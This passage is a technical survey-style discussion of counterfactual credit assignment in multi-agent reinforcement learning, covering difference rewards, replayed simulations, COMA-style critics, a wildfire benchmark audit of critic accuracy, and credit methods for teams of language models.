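A formula for the team's score also lets agents explore without adding noise to each other's rewards. Moghaddasi describes CLEAN, a 2014 method by HolmesParker and colleagues in which every agent always takes the action it currently rates highest. To explore, each agent uses the formula to calculate what the team would have scored if that agent had acted differently.

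A reward formula covers only the current step. Working out what would have happened in later steps also requires the environment's dynamics, which usually means running a simulator.

### Rerunning the simulator once per agent

Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, used FACET, a simulator of US airspace developed at NASA. Each agent controlled a "fix", a location that flight plans pass through, and chose how many miles apart the approaching aircraft had to stay. Wider spacing reduced congestion beyond the fix but delayed the aircraft heading towards it. The team's score was the negative of a weighted sum of delay and congestion. Computing the score from aircraft counts took microseconds, but running the simulation to get those counts took seconds.

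Each agent acted once per episode. Computing the exact difference reward took one run with all the agents' real choices, plus one run per agent with that agent's spacing replaced by a fixed value. With 20 agents, each learning episode took 21 runs.

Tumer and Agogino also estimated the difference reward without extra runs. They assumed that the agents' effects on the number of aircraft in a sector roughly add up. Let $k$ be the count in the actual run, and let $\bar k(a^i)$ be the average count in past runs in which the agent chose $a^i$. The estimated count under the comparison action is

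$$\hat k = k-\bar k(a^i)+\bar k(c^i)$$

Suppose a sector has a capacity of 30 aircraft and the run produced exactly 30. In past runs, the count averaged 28 when this agent chose its current spacing and 33 when it chose the default, so the estimated count under the default is $30-28+33=35$. For a sector with $k$ aircraft, at or above its capacity $c$, the congestion penalty per time step was $50e^{0.3(k-c)}$, which is 50 for 30 aircraft and about 224 for 35. The agent therefore gets credit for avoiding an additional penalty of about 174. The estimate starts from the actual count, which includes the effects of the other agents' choices in that run, so much of the noise from those choices still cancels.

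A second version of the estimate replaced $\bar k(c^i)$ with the average count over all past runs, which draws on more data. These are the results for 20 agents and two congested areas, averaged over 30 trials, with scores closer to zero being better:

| Agents learned from | Simulator runs | Learning episodes | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimate using the overall average | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
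| Estimate using the default action | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Team reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |

With the same number of simulator runs, the estimates did better than the exact difference reward because the agents could learn from 21 times as many episodes. Even so, 100 episodes with the exact difference reward gave a better result than 2,100 with the team reward. The estimates worked no better than the team reward early in training, when there were few past runs to average. They also benefited from a setup where usually only one agent affected each aircraft.

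The amount of simulation rises steeply when agents act many times per episode. Suppose eight agents act for 100 steps, and for each agent at each step we substitute one alternative action and simulate to the end of the episode. This takes 40,400 simulated steps. Simulating only the current step takes 800 but misses every later effect.

### Sharing random events between runs

If the simulator involves chance, two runs can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Let $X$ be the score of the real run and $Y$ the score of the comparison run. The variance of the difference is

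$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Suppose chance gives each run's score a standard deviation of 5, while the agent's action changes the expected score by 0.5. If the two runs have independent random events, the covariance is zero and the difference has a standard deviation of about 7.1. Estimating the action's effect with a standard error of 0.1 then takes 5,000 pairs of runs. If the runs share their random events, a technique called common random numbers, and their scores have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 and 50 pairs are enough. The expected difference is the same either way.

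Starting both runs from the same random seed is often not enough. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If removing an agent or making it stand still causes the program to draw one fewer number, every later event gets a number that belonged to a different event in the real run. This may change unrelated parts of the simulation, such as the weather. One remedy is to tie each random number to a specific event and time step, so that an extra or missing draw doesn't shift the others.

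This problem also affects simulations of disease. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) found that misaligned random numbers can hide small differences between simulated scenarios. Aligning the numbers cut the simulations needed for a given standard error by more than a factor of ten in some applications. For difference rewards, Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator saves the state of its random number generator along with the state of the fire, so both replays of a step get the same random events.

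Using the same random events in both runs helps less as the runs drift apart. If a fire reaches a village in only one run, the random events in that village have no counterpart in the other. Some environments don't allow replays. Foerster and colleagues note that researchers can set many simple simulators to any state and replay them exactly, but can't do this with the video game StarCraft. Replaying is easier with teams of language models, because the text so far determines the state.

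### Learning a model of the reward

Without a formula or a simulator that can go back, the agents' own experience can serve as training data. Every step provides a state, a joint action and the reward that followed. Dr.ReinforceR, the second method from Castellini and colleagues, trains a network $\hat r_\psi(s,\mathbf{a})$ to predict the reward by minimising the squared error. It then estimates the difference reward as

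$$\hat D^i_t = r_t-\sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s_t)\,\hat r_\psi\big(s_t,(\mathbf{a}^{-i}_t,b)\big)$$

The first term is the reward the team actually received, so only the comparison term contains prediction errors. For the current step, these errors do not depend on the agent's action, so they can add noise to the update but do not change its average.

The network takes the full state and every agent's action as input. These are available in training but often not afterwards, when agents need only their own policies to act. An earlier method by Colby and colleagues avoided the need for every agent's action by giving each agent its own model $\hat r_{\psi^i}(s,a^i)$, which predicts the team reward from the state and that agent's action alone. This loses much of the benefit of the subtraction, because the model can only predict the team reward for average behaviour by the teammates, and the effect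 of their actual behaviour on a given step no longer cancels. In the example with 100 independent contributions, subtracting such a prediction would leave the variance at $100\sigma^2$, whereas using the teammates' actual actions reduces it to $\sigma^2$.

Castellini and colleagues also added artificial noise to the rewards used in the comparison. Difference rewards were fairly robust to noise that was equally likely to raise or lower a reward, probably because such errors tend to cancel in the average. Replacing some rewards with zero did more damage, especially in a task where almost every state had a nonzero reward.

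### Learning action values with a critic

COMA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, applies the subtraction to action values instead of immediate rewards. A critic learns these values, and the agent's "advantage" is the value of the joint action minus the average over the agent's own policy:

$$A^{\mathrm{COMA}}_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big)$$

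Take the agent that can open a door for its teammate, and suppose it gets this choice only once. Standing still leads to a return of 0, taking the crumb to 0.2, and opening the door to a discounted 0.9. The agent's policy chooses these with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a correct critic, the average is

$$0.5\times 0+0.3\times 0.2+0.2\times 0.9=0.24$$

The table also shows what happens if the critic undervalues the door at 0.1, which lowers the average to 0.08:

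| Action | Probability | Correct value | Advantage | Value with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.5 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Take the crumb | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Open the door | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With a correct critic, COMA makes the agent open the door more often, although the sum of one-step difference rewards failed in this case. COMA's action values include the reward that the teammate collects later, and COMA subtracts only the comparison for the current step.

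With the error, taking the crumb has the highest advantage. A mistake about one action therefore also changes the credit for the other two. The mistake can last, because an agent that seldom opens the door gives the critic few examples that would correct it. A mistake that adds the same amount to all three values would not change the credit, so the critic mainly needs to get the differences between the actions' values right.

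COMA holds the average fixed during each update, so it avoids the self-consistency problem.

A naive critic, with one output for every joint action, would need 100,000 outputs for five agents with ten actions each. COMA's critic instead takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs ten values, one for each of the agent's own actions. One pass through the network is enough to compute an agent's advantage.

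Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles between small teams of units, training each method 35 times. COMA won an average of 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of its battles on the four maps. When they replaced its average over one agent's actions with an ordinary state value, which averages over all agents' actions, the win rates fell to 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. The counterfactual comparison therefore helped, though the gap on the first map was within the margin of error. A simple hand-written strategy won 63% of battles on the fourth map, more than COMA's average.

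Training a critic is harder than training a reward network. The reward for a given state and joint action is fixed, but the return also depends on what the agents do next, so it changes whenever their policies do. COMA also trains its critic on targets built partly from the critic's own predictions for later steps (bootstrapping), so errors can spread from one state to another.

### What the convergence proofs assume

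Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, a joint policy that small changes to its parameters cannot improve. The proof requires, among other things, that the critic learn sufficiently faster than the policies and have a form compatible with them. It also assumes training targets built from complete returns. The proof does not directly cover the StarCraft experiments, which used a deep network and partly bootstrapped targets.

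Another problem, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), is that COMA's critic depends on the state alone. Agents that see only part of the state may arrive in the same state with different memories and then act differently. The expected return therefore depends on their observation histories too, so a critic should take these as input.

Castellini and colleagues claim that Dr.Reinforce also converges to a local optimum if every agent sees the full state and the policies meet standard conditions from single-agent theory. They extend the claim to learned reward networks, even inaccurate ones. The convergence claim relies on their proof that the comparison terms leave the expected update unchanged, but the door problem showed that this proof fails for later comparison terms.

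The 2022 journal version acknowledges part of this problem. When agents see only part of the state, an agent's later histories include its current action, so later comparison terms depend on that action. Castellini and colleagues conclude that performance could then be "unstable or arbitrarily bad". They keep the original claim for agents that see the full state.

The journal version suggests three remedies without testing them. Two change how the average treats the agent's histories, by using a fixed policy or only the current history, but neither removes the dependence through later states. The third uses the potential-based method of Devlin and colleagues, in which the later comparison terms cancel.

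### Rovers, predators and StarCraft

Castellini and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 10-by-10 grid with teams of three, five and eight agents. In the multi-rover task, the agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. The reward depended on the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, with a penalty for collisions. In the predator–prey task, the prey moved at random, and the team received a reward whenever the prey was within one cell of a predator. The researchers compared Dr.Reinforce and Dr.ReinforceR with COMA, Colby and colleagues' local reward models, ordinary REINFORCE with the team reward, and a central critic without a counterfactual comparison.

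Castellini and colleagues published two versions of the results, which differ considerably. In the 2020 preprint, with ten training runs per setting, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies with three rovers. With five and eight rovers, both fell short, though Dr.ReinforceR still outperformed COMA. Dr.Reinforce, which used the exact reward, still did well. Castellini and colleagues suggest that Dr.ReinforceR may have fallen short because its reward network had become less accurate on randomly chosen states and actions. They also suspect that policies can settle on poor behaviour before the network becomes accurate, and then fail to recover. In predator–prey, Dr.ReinforceR came close to the exact version at every team size, while COMA did worse than plain REINFORCE with five and eight predators.

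In the 2022 version, with 30 runs per setting, COMA now fell behind even in teams of three rovers. Dr.ReinforceR generally matched the exact version in both tasks. In the rover task, the lead of these two methods over the others shrank as the teams grew. Castellini and colleagues suggest that the difference reward may send several agents towards the landmark farthest from the team, leaving another landmark uncovered. In predator–prey, COMA did extremely poorly, while plain REINFORCE and the local reward models nearly matched the new methods. Each predator could help by staying near the prey, so coordination mattered less.

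The two versions also used different network sizes and learning rates. The learning rate for COMA's policies was 0.00005 in the preprint's rover task and 200 times higher, 0.01, in the journal's. Both times, the researchers chose the rate with three agents and kept it for larger teams. Exact difference rewards have an advantage in both versions, so the evidence for that advantage is stronger than the evidence for any particular team size at which COMA begins to fail.

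The journal version adds experiments on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, with ten runs per map. The game could not provide rewards for untaken actions, so only Dr.ReinforceR, the version with a reward network, could run. It almost never did worse than the other methods and clearly outperformed COMA on several maps with mixed unit types. COMA did better on one map, perhaps because winning there required sacrificing immediate rewards. Dr.ReinforceR sometimes earned high rewards without winning many battles, because the reward includes damage to enemies.

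### Later comparisons and per-agent values

Later work on StarCraft was less favourable to both methods. Li and colleagues used MAPPO, a widely used method that normally gives every agent the same advantage. When they substituted COMA's advantage, learning was unstable and results were poor on all nine maps. The same happened with full difference rewards ($\beta=1$). Castellini and colleagues had shown that Dr.ReinforceR can beat COMA, but they did not compare it with MAPPO, so their results do not establish that it beats a strong method without individual credit. Moghaddasi later found that exact one-step difference rewards improved MAPPO, while COMA's credit did not.

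Another option is to learn a separate value for each agent. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, train a network to predict the expected return when the teammates' current actions are fixed and the agent draws its own action from its policy. Call this value $\bar Q^i_t$. It is the same average that COMA subtracts, but the network learns it directly instead of first learning a value for each of the agent's actions. Their method, GPAE, computes the advantage as

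$$A^{\mathrm{GPAE}}_{i,t}=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\left(r_{t+l}+\gamma\bar Q^i_{t+l+1}-\bar Q^i_{t+l}\right)$$

At $\lambda=1$, the later values cancel, leaving the team's return minus $\bar Q^i_t$. The agent's current action does not affect $\bar Q^i_t$, so the expected update is unbiased, and an action that helps later, such as opening a door, keeps its credit. However, the return still contains noise from teammates' later actions. Smaller values of $\lambda$ reduce this noise but rely more on the network's predictions. GPAE can also reuse experience from older policies, with weights that correct for changes in how likely each agent is to take the recorded actions.

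In one test, three agents fought a StarCraft-style battle in which one of them had a 5% chance of stopping at each step. Kim and colleagues measured how much lower each method rated the agent that stopped than its teammates. GPAE produced the largest gap. COMA produced a larger gap than Li and colleagues' DAE but won far fewer battles than the other methods. Kim and colleagues attribute COMA's low win rate to its reliance on the critic's prediction at a single step, while the other methods also use rewards from later steps. A method can therefore identify the agent that made a mistake and still train the team poorly.

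### What each approach costs

The table shows the extra work per step for $N$ agents with $m$ actions each. Replacing an agent's action with a default requires evaluating one alternative per agent, while averaging over the agent's actions requires evaluating up to $m$.

| Source of the comparison | What it requires | Extra work per step | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known formula | The reward formula, the state and all agents' actions | $N$ to $Nm$ reward evaluations | None within the step |
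| Simulator | The ability to return to a saved moment | $N$ to $Nm$ replays, each one step or longer | Chance differences between runs, unless they share random events |
| Reward network | The state and all agents' actions during training | $N$ network passes if it outputs a reward for each action | Wrong rewards for rarely tried actions |
| COMA's critic | The state and all agents' actions during training | $N$ network passes | Wrong values for rarely tried actions, and targets that change during training |

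In a task with eight agents and 20 actions each, comparing each agent's action with a default takes eight simulator replays per step, and averaging over all of each agent's actions takes up to 160. A learned reward model or critic replaces these replays with a few network passes but needs many training examples first.

All four approaches normally use the teammates' actions. This is rarely a problem when designers train the whole team in a laboratory, but an agent that has to learn after deployment may not be able to see them. Castellini and colleagues suggest local reward models for this case, though they accept that these are less accurate.

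Rarely tried actions are a problem for every learned comparison. If one of eight agents opens a door in 1% of episodes, 10,000 episodes provide only 100 examples. If its seven teammates have five actions each, their actions at that moment can combine in 78,125 ways. The network must generalise from the few combinations that occurred, whereas a formula or a simulator can evaluate an action that no agent has ever tried.

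## Testing whether the assigned credit is correct

Researchers usually judge a critic by how closely it predicts the team's return or how well the agents it trains perform. Neither measures the credit itself. Credit is a difference between the values of several actions in the same situation, and this difference can be much smaller than the error in any one of the values.

### Accurate returns and wrong credit

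Suppose a team's return varies between situations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a critic predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.95, meaning that it accounts for 95% of the variance. The critic's typical error is then $20\sqrt{1-0.95}\approx 4.5$ points. In one situation, an agent chooses between actions X and Y with equal probability. The table compares the true expected returns with the predictions of this critic and of a second, less accurate one:

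| | Value of X | Value of Y | Average | Credit for X | Credit for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 60.0 | 60.5 | 60.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| First critic | 62.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Second critic | 50.0 | 50.5 | 50.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The first critic is off by at most 2 points, less than its typical error, but its credit has the wrong sign and is six times too large. The second critic is off by 10 points for both actions, and these equal errors cancel, so its credit is exactly right.

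Nearly equal errors may not cancel well enough. If the errors for X and Y each have a standard deviation of 4.5 points and their correlation is 0.99, the error in the gap between X and Y still has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, more than the true gap of 0.5.

A critic can fit returns well even if its estimates don't depend on the agent's action. If that action accounts for 1% of the variance in returns, a critic that gives all the agent's actions the same value can reach an $R^2$ of 0.99, but every credit it assigns to the agent is zero.

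Earlier studies came close to testing this. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), found that the true value function would have removed much more noise from a single agent's policy updates than the learned value network did. Castellini and colleagues compared the predictions of COMA's critic with averages over 100 simulated continuations, which tested the values but not the differences between them. In their predator–prey task, the critic's error was very low in the larger teams, but the agents it trained did poorly. They suggest that the critic had fitted the values of a poor policy and gave the agents little help in finding a better one.

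### A wildfire simulator with exact replays

Moghaddasi built a benchmark called FLARE to test directly whether assigned credit is correct. A fire starts in a random 5-by-5 square on a 64-by-64 grid and spreads randomly for up to 100 steps. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it. Each agent chooses one of five movements and one of four suppression options, for 20 possible actions. It sees a 21-by-21 window of the map and a coarse summary of the whole fire, but not its teammates' positions.

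A hand crew's fireline removes the fuel from one cell, and a bulldozer's from up to three. Each line must start from the map's edge or another line. Ground crews can also put out a single burning cell with water. An aircraft can wet up to nine cells for one step if it has water, no flight ban is in force and no ground crew is next to the target.

The team reward at each step is the negative of the burning added in that step, divided by the number of cells. Moghaddasi compares policies using a burn score, where lower is better. The score is the time each cell spent burning, up to a cap, averaged over the map.

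FLARE can replay from any saved moment several times, with different actions but the same random events. For training, it replays one step without an agent's suppression. The agent's difference reward is the burning that its suppression prevented in that step. To grade critics, FLARE runs the replays to the end of the episode, so they include later effects.

The difference reward is never negative, because suppression cannot make the fire worse. It is zero if a teammate treats the same cells in the same way. The choice of comparison matters a lot in other tasks, but here deleting only the suppression, repeating the move without it, and keeping the agent in place all gave the same immediate credit in 256 sampled cases.

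Using the same random events in both replays made the difference reward much less noisy. When Moghaddasi repeated the calculation at 32 saved moments with an independent fire in each replay, the variance of the difference reward rose 934-fold, so a designer would need 934 times as many replays for the same precision. About 47% of the sampled credits were negative, although the true credit cannot be negative.

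### What agents learned from each signal

Moghaddasi trained agents with four different signals. All of them used MAPPO, the same policy network and the same budget of about three million agent steps. Each signal had eight runs with different random seeds, and every finished policy fought the same 30 new fires. The scores are averages over the middle four of the eight runs:

| Training signal | What each agent receives | Burn score | 95% interval |
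|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team reward | 26.6% | 26.1–26.9% |
| Local reward | The number of cells it treated on or next to burning cells | 24.7% | 24.0–25.8% |
| Replayed difference reward | The burning its suppression prevented in that step | 20.9% | 19.1–22.8% |
| COMA-style credit | A learned critic's counterfactual advantage | 27.0% | 26.6–27.4% |

The difference reward beat both the shared and the local reward in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. The local reward is an important control because it also gives each agent its own feedback, but needs no replays. It beat the shared reward in all eight pairs, so part of the gain comes from rewarding agents for working near the fire. However, it also rewards two agents for treating the same cell, and rewards suppression that saves nothing. The difference reward, which measures what each action prevented, lowered the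 burn score by a further 3.9 points on average.

The difference reward's advantage might have depended on two of the simulator's rules: ground crews had unlimited water, and firelines could not start from burned ground. Moghaddasi changed both and retrained the agents. In this later round, agents trained with the difference reward scored 19.3% under the standard rules (lower is better), 7.3 points better than those trained with the shared reward. Their lead was 5.2 points when ground crews had to carry and refill their water. With both changes, the scores were 21.2% for the shared reward, 17.5% for the local reward, and 11.3% for the difference reward. Agents trained with the difference reward scored better in every seed pair under every set of rules.

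Moghaddasi also tested the trained policies in an earlier version of the simulator, with larger fires, several fires at once, tighter limits on aircraft, and a team with more aircraft. Agents trained with difference rewards did best among the trained agents in every test, but a scripted strategy with full knowledge of the fire beat them when there were several fires or more aircraft.

These difference rewards cover only one step, so they have the many-step bias of the door problem. A fireline may stop the fire ten steps after a crew digs it, and by then removing the crew's current action changes nothing. On one fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, crews trained with the difference reward mostly put out burning cells at the fire's edge, which earns reward immediately. This is consistent with the bias, but one fire is not enough to establish it. One-step difference rewards beat the alternatives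 in this simulator, though longer replays might do better.

The COMA-style result needs more caution. A policy computes its action probabilities from scores, which FLARE limits to between −10 and 10. In four of the eight runs, every score in the trajectories Moghaddasi checked was outside these limits, so the learning updates for those decisions were zero and the policies had stopped changing. Two of these policies ended up repeating the same fixed action and got identical scores on all 30 fires.

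This saturation does not seem to explain the poor result. The four unsaturated policies averaged 26.9%, slightly worse than the 26.7% that the shared-reward policies averaged with the same seeds. Moghaddasi then removed the limits and retrained all eight policies, which scored 27.3% and did worse than the shared reward in every pair. Training the critic on replayed one-step outcomes of actions the agents had not taken improved this to 26.9%, still worse in every pair. Twelve other critic settings, tested under earlier rules, did not beat the shared reward either.

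### Grading the critics action by action

To see what was wrong with the credit, Moghaddasi took the critics from the four unsaturated runs and froze the policies they had trained. Each critic was tested at eight saved moments. At each moment, each of the eight agents tried all 20 actions, with 16 replays per action, which made 20,480 replays per critic. Teammates kept their real actions for the current step and then reacted to what they observed.

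Let $G_m(b)$ be the team's discounted return in replay $m$ when agent $i$ takes action $b$. The replay credit over $M$ replays is

$$\hat A^i(b)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[G_m(b)-\sum_{b'}\pi^i(b')\,G_m(b')\Big]$$

This is the quantity that a COMA-style critic tries to predict. The table gives the results for the four critics, with all sizes and errors in thousandths of a unit of return:

| Training seed | $R^2$ for returns | Typical error in returns | Typical size of replay credit | Typical error in critic's credit | Credit error divided by credit size |
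|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 11.7 | 0.14 | 1.26 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 15.9 | 0.12 | 1.79 | 14.9 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 11.6 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 2.09 | 12.2 |

For the first critic, the error in the predicted return is about 80 times the size of the credit. Much of that error is the same for all of an agent's actions and cancels, but the remaining error is still nine times the size of the credit. A critic that gave every action a credit of zero would have been more accurate than any of these four.

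The high $R^2$ is less impressive than it looks, because a critic can explain much of the variation in returns just by tracking how far the episode has advanced. The moments for these critics ranged from step 18 to step 96, and a fire has far more time to do damage from step 18 than from step 96.

More replays made the critics look worse. Noise in the replays inflates the measured credit, since on average

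$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A^i(b)^2\big]=A^i(b)^2+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M}$$

where $A^i(b)$ is the true credit and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of a single replay's estimate. With 16 replays, the measured credit was about as large as its own noise, so the true credit may be much smaller than the table suggests. At earlier moments in the episode, Moghaddasi raised the number of replays from 16 to 64, and the critics' credit came out 20 to 42 times too large. The full range of 9 to 42 is therefore more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

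Credit of the wrong size need not harm training. MAPPO rescales the advantages in every batch, so multiplying all of them by ten would change nothing. What matters more is whether good actions get more credit than bad ones. Two findings suggest that the critics did poorly here as well. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases per critic, all 20 actions led to exactly the same return in every replay, and the critic still preferred some to others. (Most of these moments came late in the episode, when there was little left to influence. Such cases were much rarer at earlier moments.)

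The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for every agent. The median rank correlation between two agents was 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. A hand crew and an aircraft in different places should seldom have the same best action. Each critic received the agent's identity, type and position, but its rankings were no more specific to the agent than those of an untrained critic. In a trial with three seeds, adding separate outputs for each agent type and replayed outcomes of untaken actions cut the correlation to between 0.14 and 0.30. The burn score was still 26.9%, so more varied rankings were not enough to make the credit useful.

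Moghaddasi could not establish the true order of the actions. Rank correlations between the critics' credit and the replay credit were close to zero, but two halves of the replay data agreed with each other hardly any better. For one critic, Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action, and the measured credit was 2.0 times its error, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.0. The measured credit contains both signal and noise, and their squares add, so the two are equal at a ratio of $\sqrt 2$, which lies inside the interval. The audit therefore supports a claim about the size of the credit, in one simulator and for four critics, but does not settle whether the critics rank actions correctly.

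### Why taken actions do not settle the credit

A critic learns from the returns that follow the actions agents took. Moghaddasi gives a short proof that these returns can leave the credit undetermined. Suppose an agent takes action A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. In the training data for one situation, it took only A, and the return was 10. Three critics that predict this return perfectly can differ about C:

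| Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Error on the training data | Credit for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In general, changing the value of an untaken action $b$ by $\lambda$ does not affect the training error, but it changes the taken action's credit by $-\pi^i(b)\,\lambda$. We therefore cannot tell from the data which of the three critics gives A the right credit, even though A is the action the data cover.

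The proof assumes that the critic can set the value of each action in each situation separately. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so what it learns about C elsewhere also affects the value it gives C here. Enough data on every action would determine the values, but FLARE has 25.6 billion joint actions at each moment, and a full training run contains about 375,000 steps of the whole team. Most of a critic's credit therefore has to come from generalisation, and a good fit to the returns does not show that the generalisation is right.

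### Critics in other tasks

Tests on language models, where replays are easier, found the same gap. In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues trained a single model to solve mathematics problems. Its critic explained 70 to 90% of the variance in returns, but when given five next steps sampled from the same point, it picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training. They estimated the true value of each step from 256 continuations.

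Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, ran a similar test on a team of two language models, one writing a plan and the other a solution. They compared rankings of alternative messages with a reference based on 16 replays per message. The critic's rank correlation with the reference was 0.29, while an estimate from only four replays reached 0.69. Two independent references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so the four-replay estimate was close to the best score the test could measure. Unlike in FLARE, the order of the alternatives was clear enough to grade the critic's ranking, and the critic still ranked them poorly.

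An imperfect critic can still be useful. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic for a single agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulator. The critic ordered only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly, but it ordered 71% correctly in the quarter of pairs where it predicted the largest gap between the two actions. The reference ordering used just three continuations per action, so some of the apparent mistakes may be noise. When the agent tried four candidate actions and took the one whose next state the critic scored highest, it completed 70.4% of its tasks, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common candidate. Misordering nearly equal actions does little harm, so a test should give more weight to the pairs in which the choice matters.

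Good team performance does not prove that the assigned credit is correct. In *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) studied teams whose members may be replaced during an episode. In an artificial task with known credit, they trained a critic to separate the effects of actions from those of replacements. Removing the constraint that keeps these effects apart raised the average return from 341 to 374, but it also raised the error in the credit around replacements from 2.1 to 3.6. The unconstrained critic estimated the ordinary effects of actions more accurately, which may be why its agents got higher returns.

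The replays need testing too. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much the agent's action mattered at 172 points in household tasks, using two independent sets of 16 replays per action. The two sets had an ordinary correlation of 0.74, which mostly reflects agreement about the large effects, but their rank correlation was only 0.33. A critic that ranks the points differently from one of these sets has therefore given only weak evidence of being wrong.

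### A procedure for testing credit

The following test needs a simulator that can return to a saved state. It combines Moghaddasi's audit with the checks that Chen et al. and Zhang applied to the reference.

1. **Save moments from the whole episode.** Choose them at random, from early steps as well as late ones. Save everything that affects what happens next, including the agents' memories and the random number generator. Replay the real actions once and confirm that the outcome is identical.

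2. **Replay every action of one agent.** Freeze all the policies, hold the teammates' current actions fixed, and run each alternative to the end of the episode. Use the same random events for all the alternatives, and new ones for each repetition. Start with 16 repetitions. If the agent has too many actions to try them all, sample some from its policy.

3. **Compute the replay credit and its error.** Within each repetition, subtract the average return over the agent's actions, weighted by its policy. Then average over the repetitions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many.

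4. **Test the replays against themselves.** Split the repetitions into two halves and compute the credit from each. If the halves disagree about the order of the actions, run more repetitions. If they still disagree, grade only the size of the critic's credit.

5. **Grade the size.** Compute the critic's average squared error against the replay credit, and compare it with the error of giving every action zero credit. Repeat this with more replays to see how far noise affects the ratio.

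6. **Grade the order, if the replays can support it.** Use one half of the repetitions to find pairs of actions that clearly differ, and the other half to check which is better. Report how often the critic agrees, and how many pairs were clear enough to count.

7. **Compare the critic's rankings across agents.** This takes no replays. If agents with different abilities and positions get the same ranking, and an untrained critic gives it too, the critic has probably not learned what each agent can do.

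8. **Train with the credit.** Keep the learning algorithm, budget and seeds the same, and compare the result with the shared reward and with a simple local reward. Test the finished policies on new episodes, and check that they were still able to change at the end of training.

A small version of the test can be enough to decide whether to use a critic to rank actions. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) describes a ventilation controller whose designers first checked their critic in ten states. The critic picked the best candidate action in five, so they ranked actions by simulation instead.

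## Removing one agent from a team of language models

Language models in a team write messages that the other models read. In 2026, several research groups applied difference rewards to such teams, because a program can go back to any message, delete or change it, and let the team continue from there. Each action is a whole message, so there are also few actions to compare. The workflows that Chen and colleagues studied have 2 to 10 messages per run, so each comparison can continue to the final answer, and a message that only helps later still gets credit.

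### When the text is enough to restore a run

Let $\tau$ be the text recorded so far and $S$ the full state, meaning everything that could affect the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues call a replay exact if, for every message $a$ that might come next, the final reward $R$ has the same distribution either way:

$$P(R \mid \tau, a) = P(R \mid S, a)$$

This holds if every agent's prompt consists only of the task, earlier messages and fixed templates. The record must also include any tools, memory and routing decisions. If a component is random, the replay can resample it, which adds noise but no bias.

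The condition fails when a message changes something outside the text. Suppose an agent books the last seat on a flight, and the team succeeds. A researcher then restores the text from before the booking and tries both the same flight and a different one. Booking the same flight now fails because the seat is gone, while booking the different flight works. The replay therefore gives the original choice negative credit, although it was a good one.

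Some methods ask a language model how the run might have gone instead of rerunning anything. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, recommends labelling such results as proxy estimates unless researchers have calibrated them against restored runs.

### Comparing the team with the Solver alone

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* introduced CCPO, which trains two models to solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each problem, the team makes $N$ attempts, and the Solver also makes $N$ attempts without the Thinker. The Thinker's margin on attempt $j$ is

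$$\Delta^{(j)} = R^{(j)}_{\text{joint}} - R^{(j)}_{\text{solo}}$$

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the margin is 1 when only the team is right, −1 when only the lone Solver is right, and 0 otherwise. CCPO then normalises it in three steps:

$$z^{(j)}=\frac{\Delta^{(j)}-\mu_\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta+\epsilon},\qquad r^{(j)}=\tanh(\alpha z^{(j)}),\qquad A^{(j)}=\frac{r^{(j)}-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

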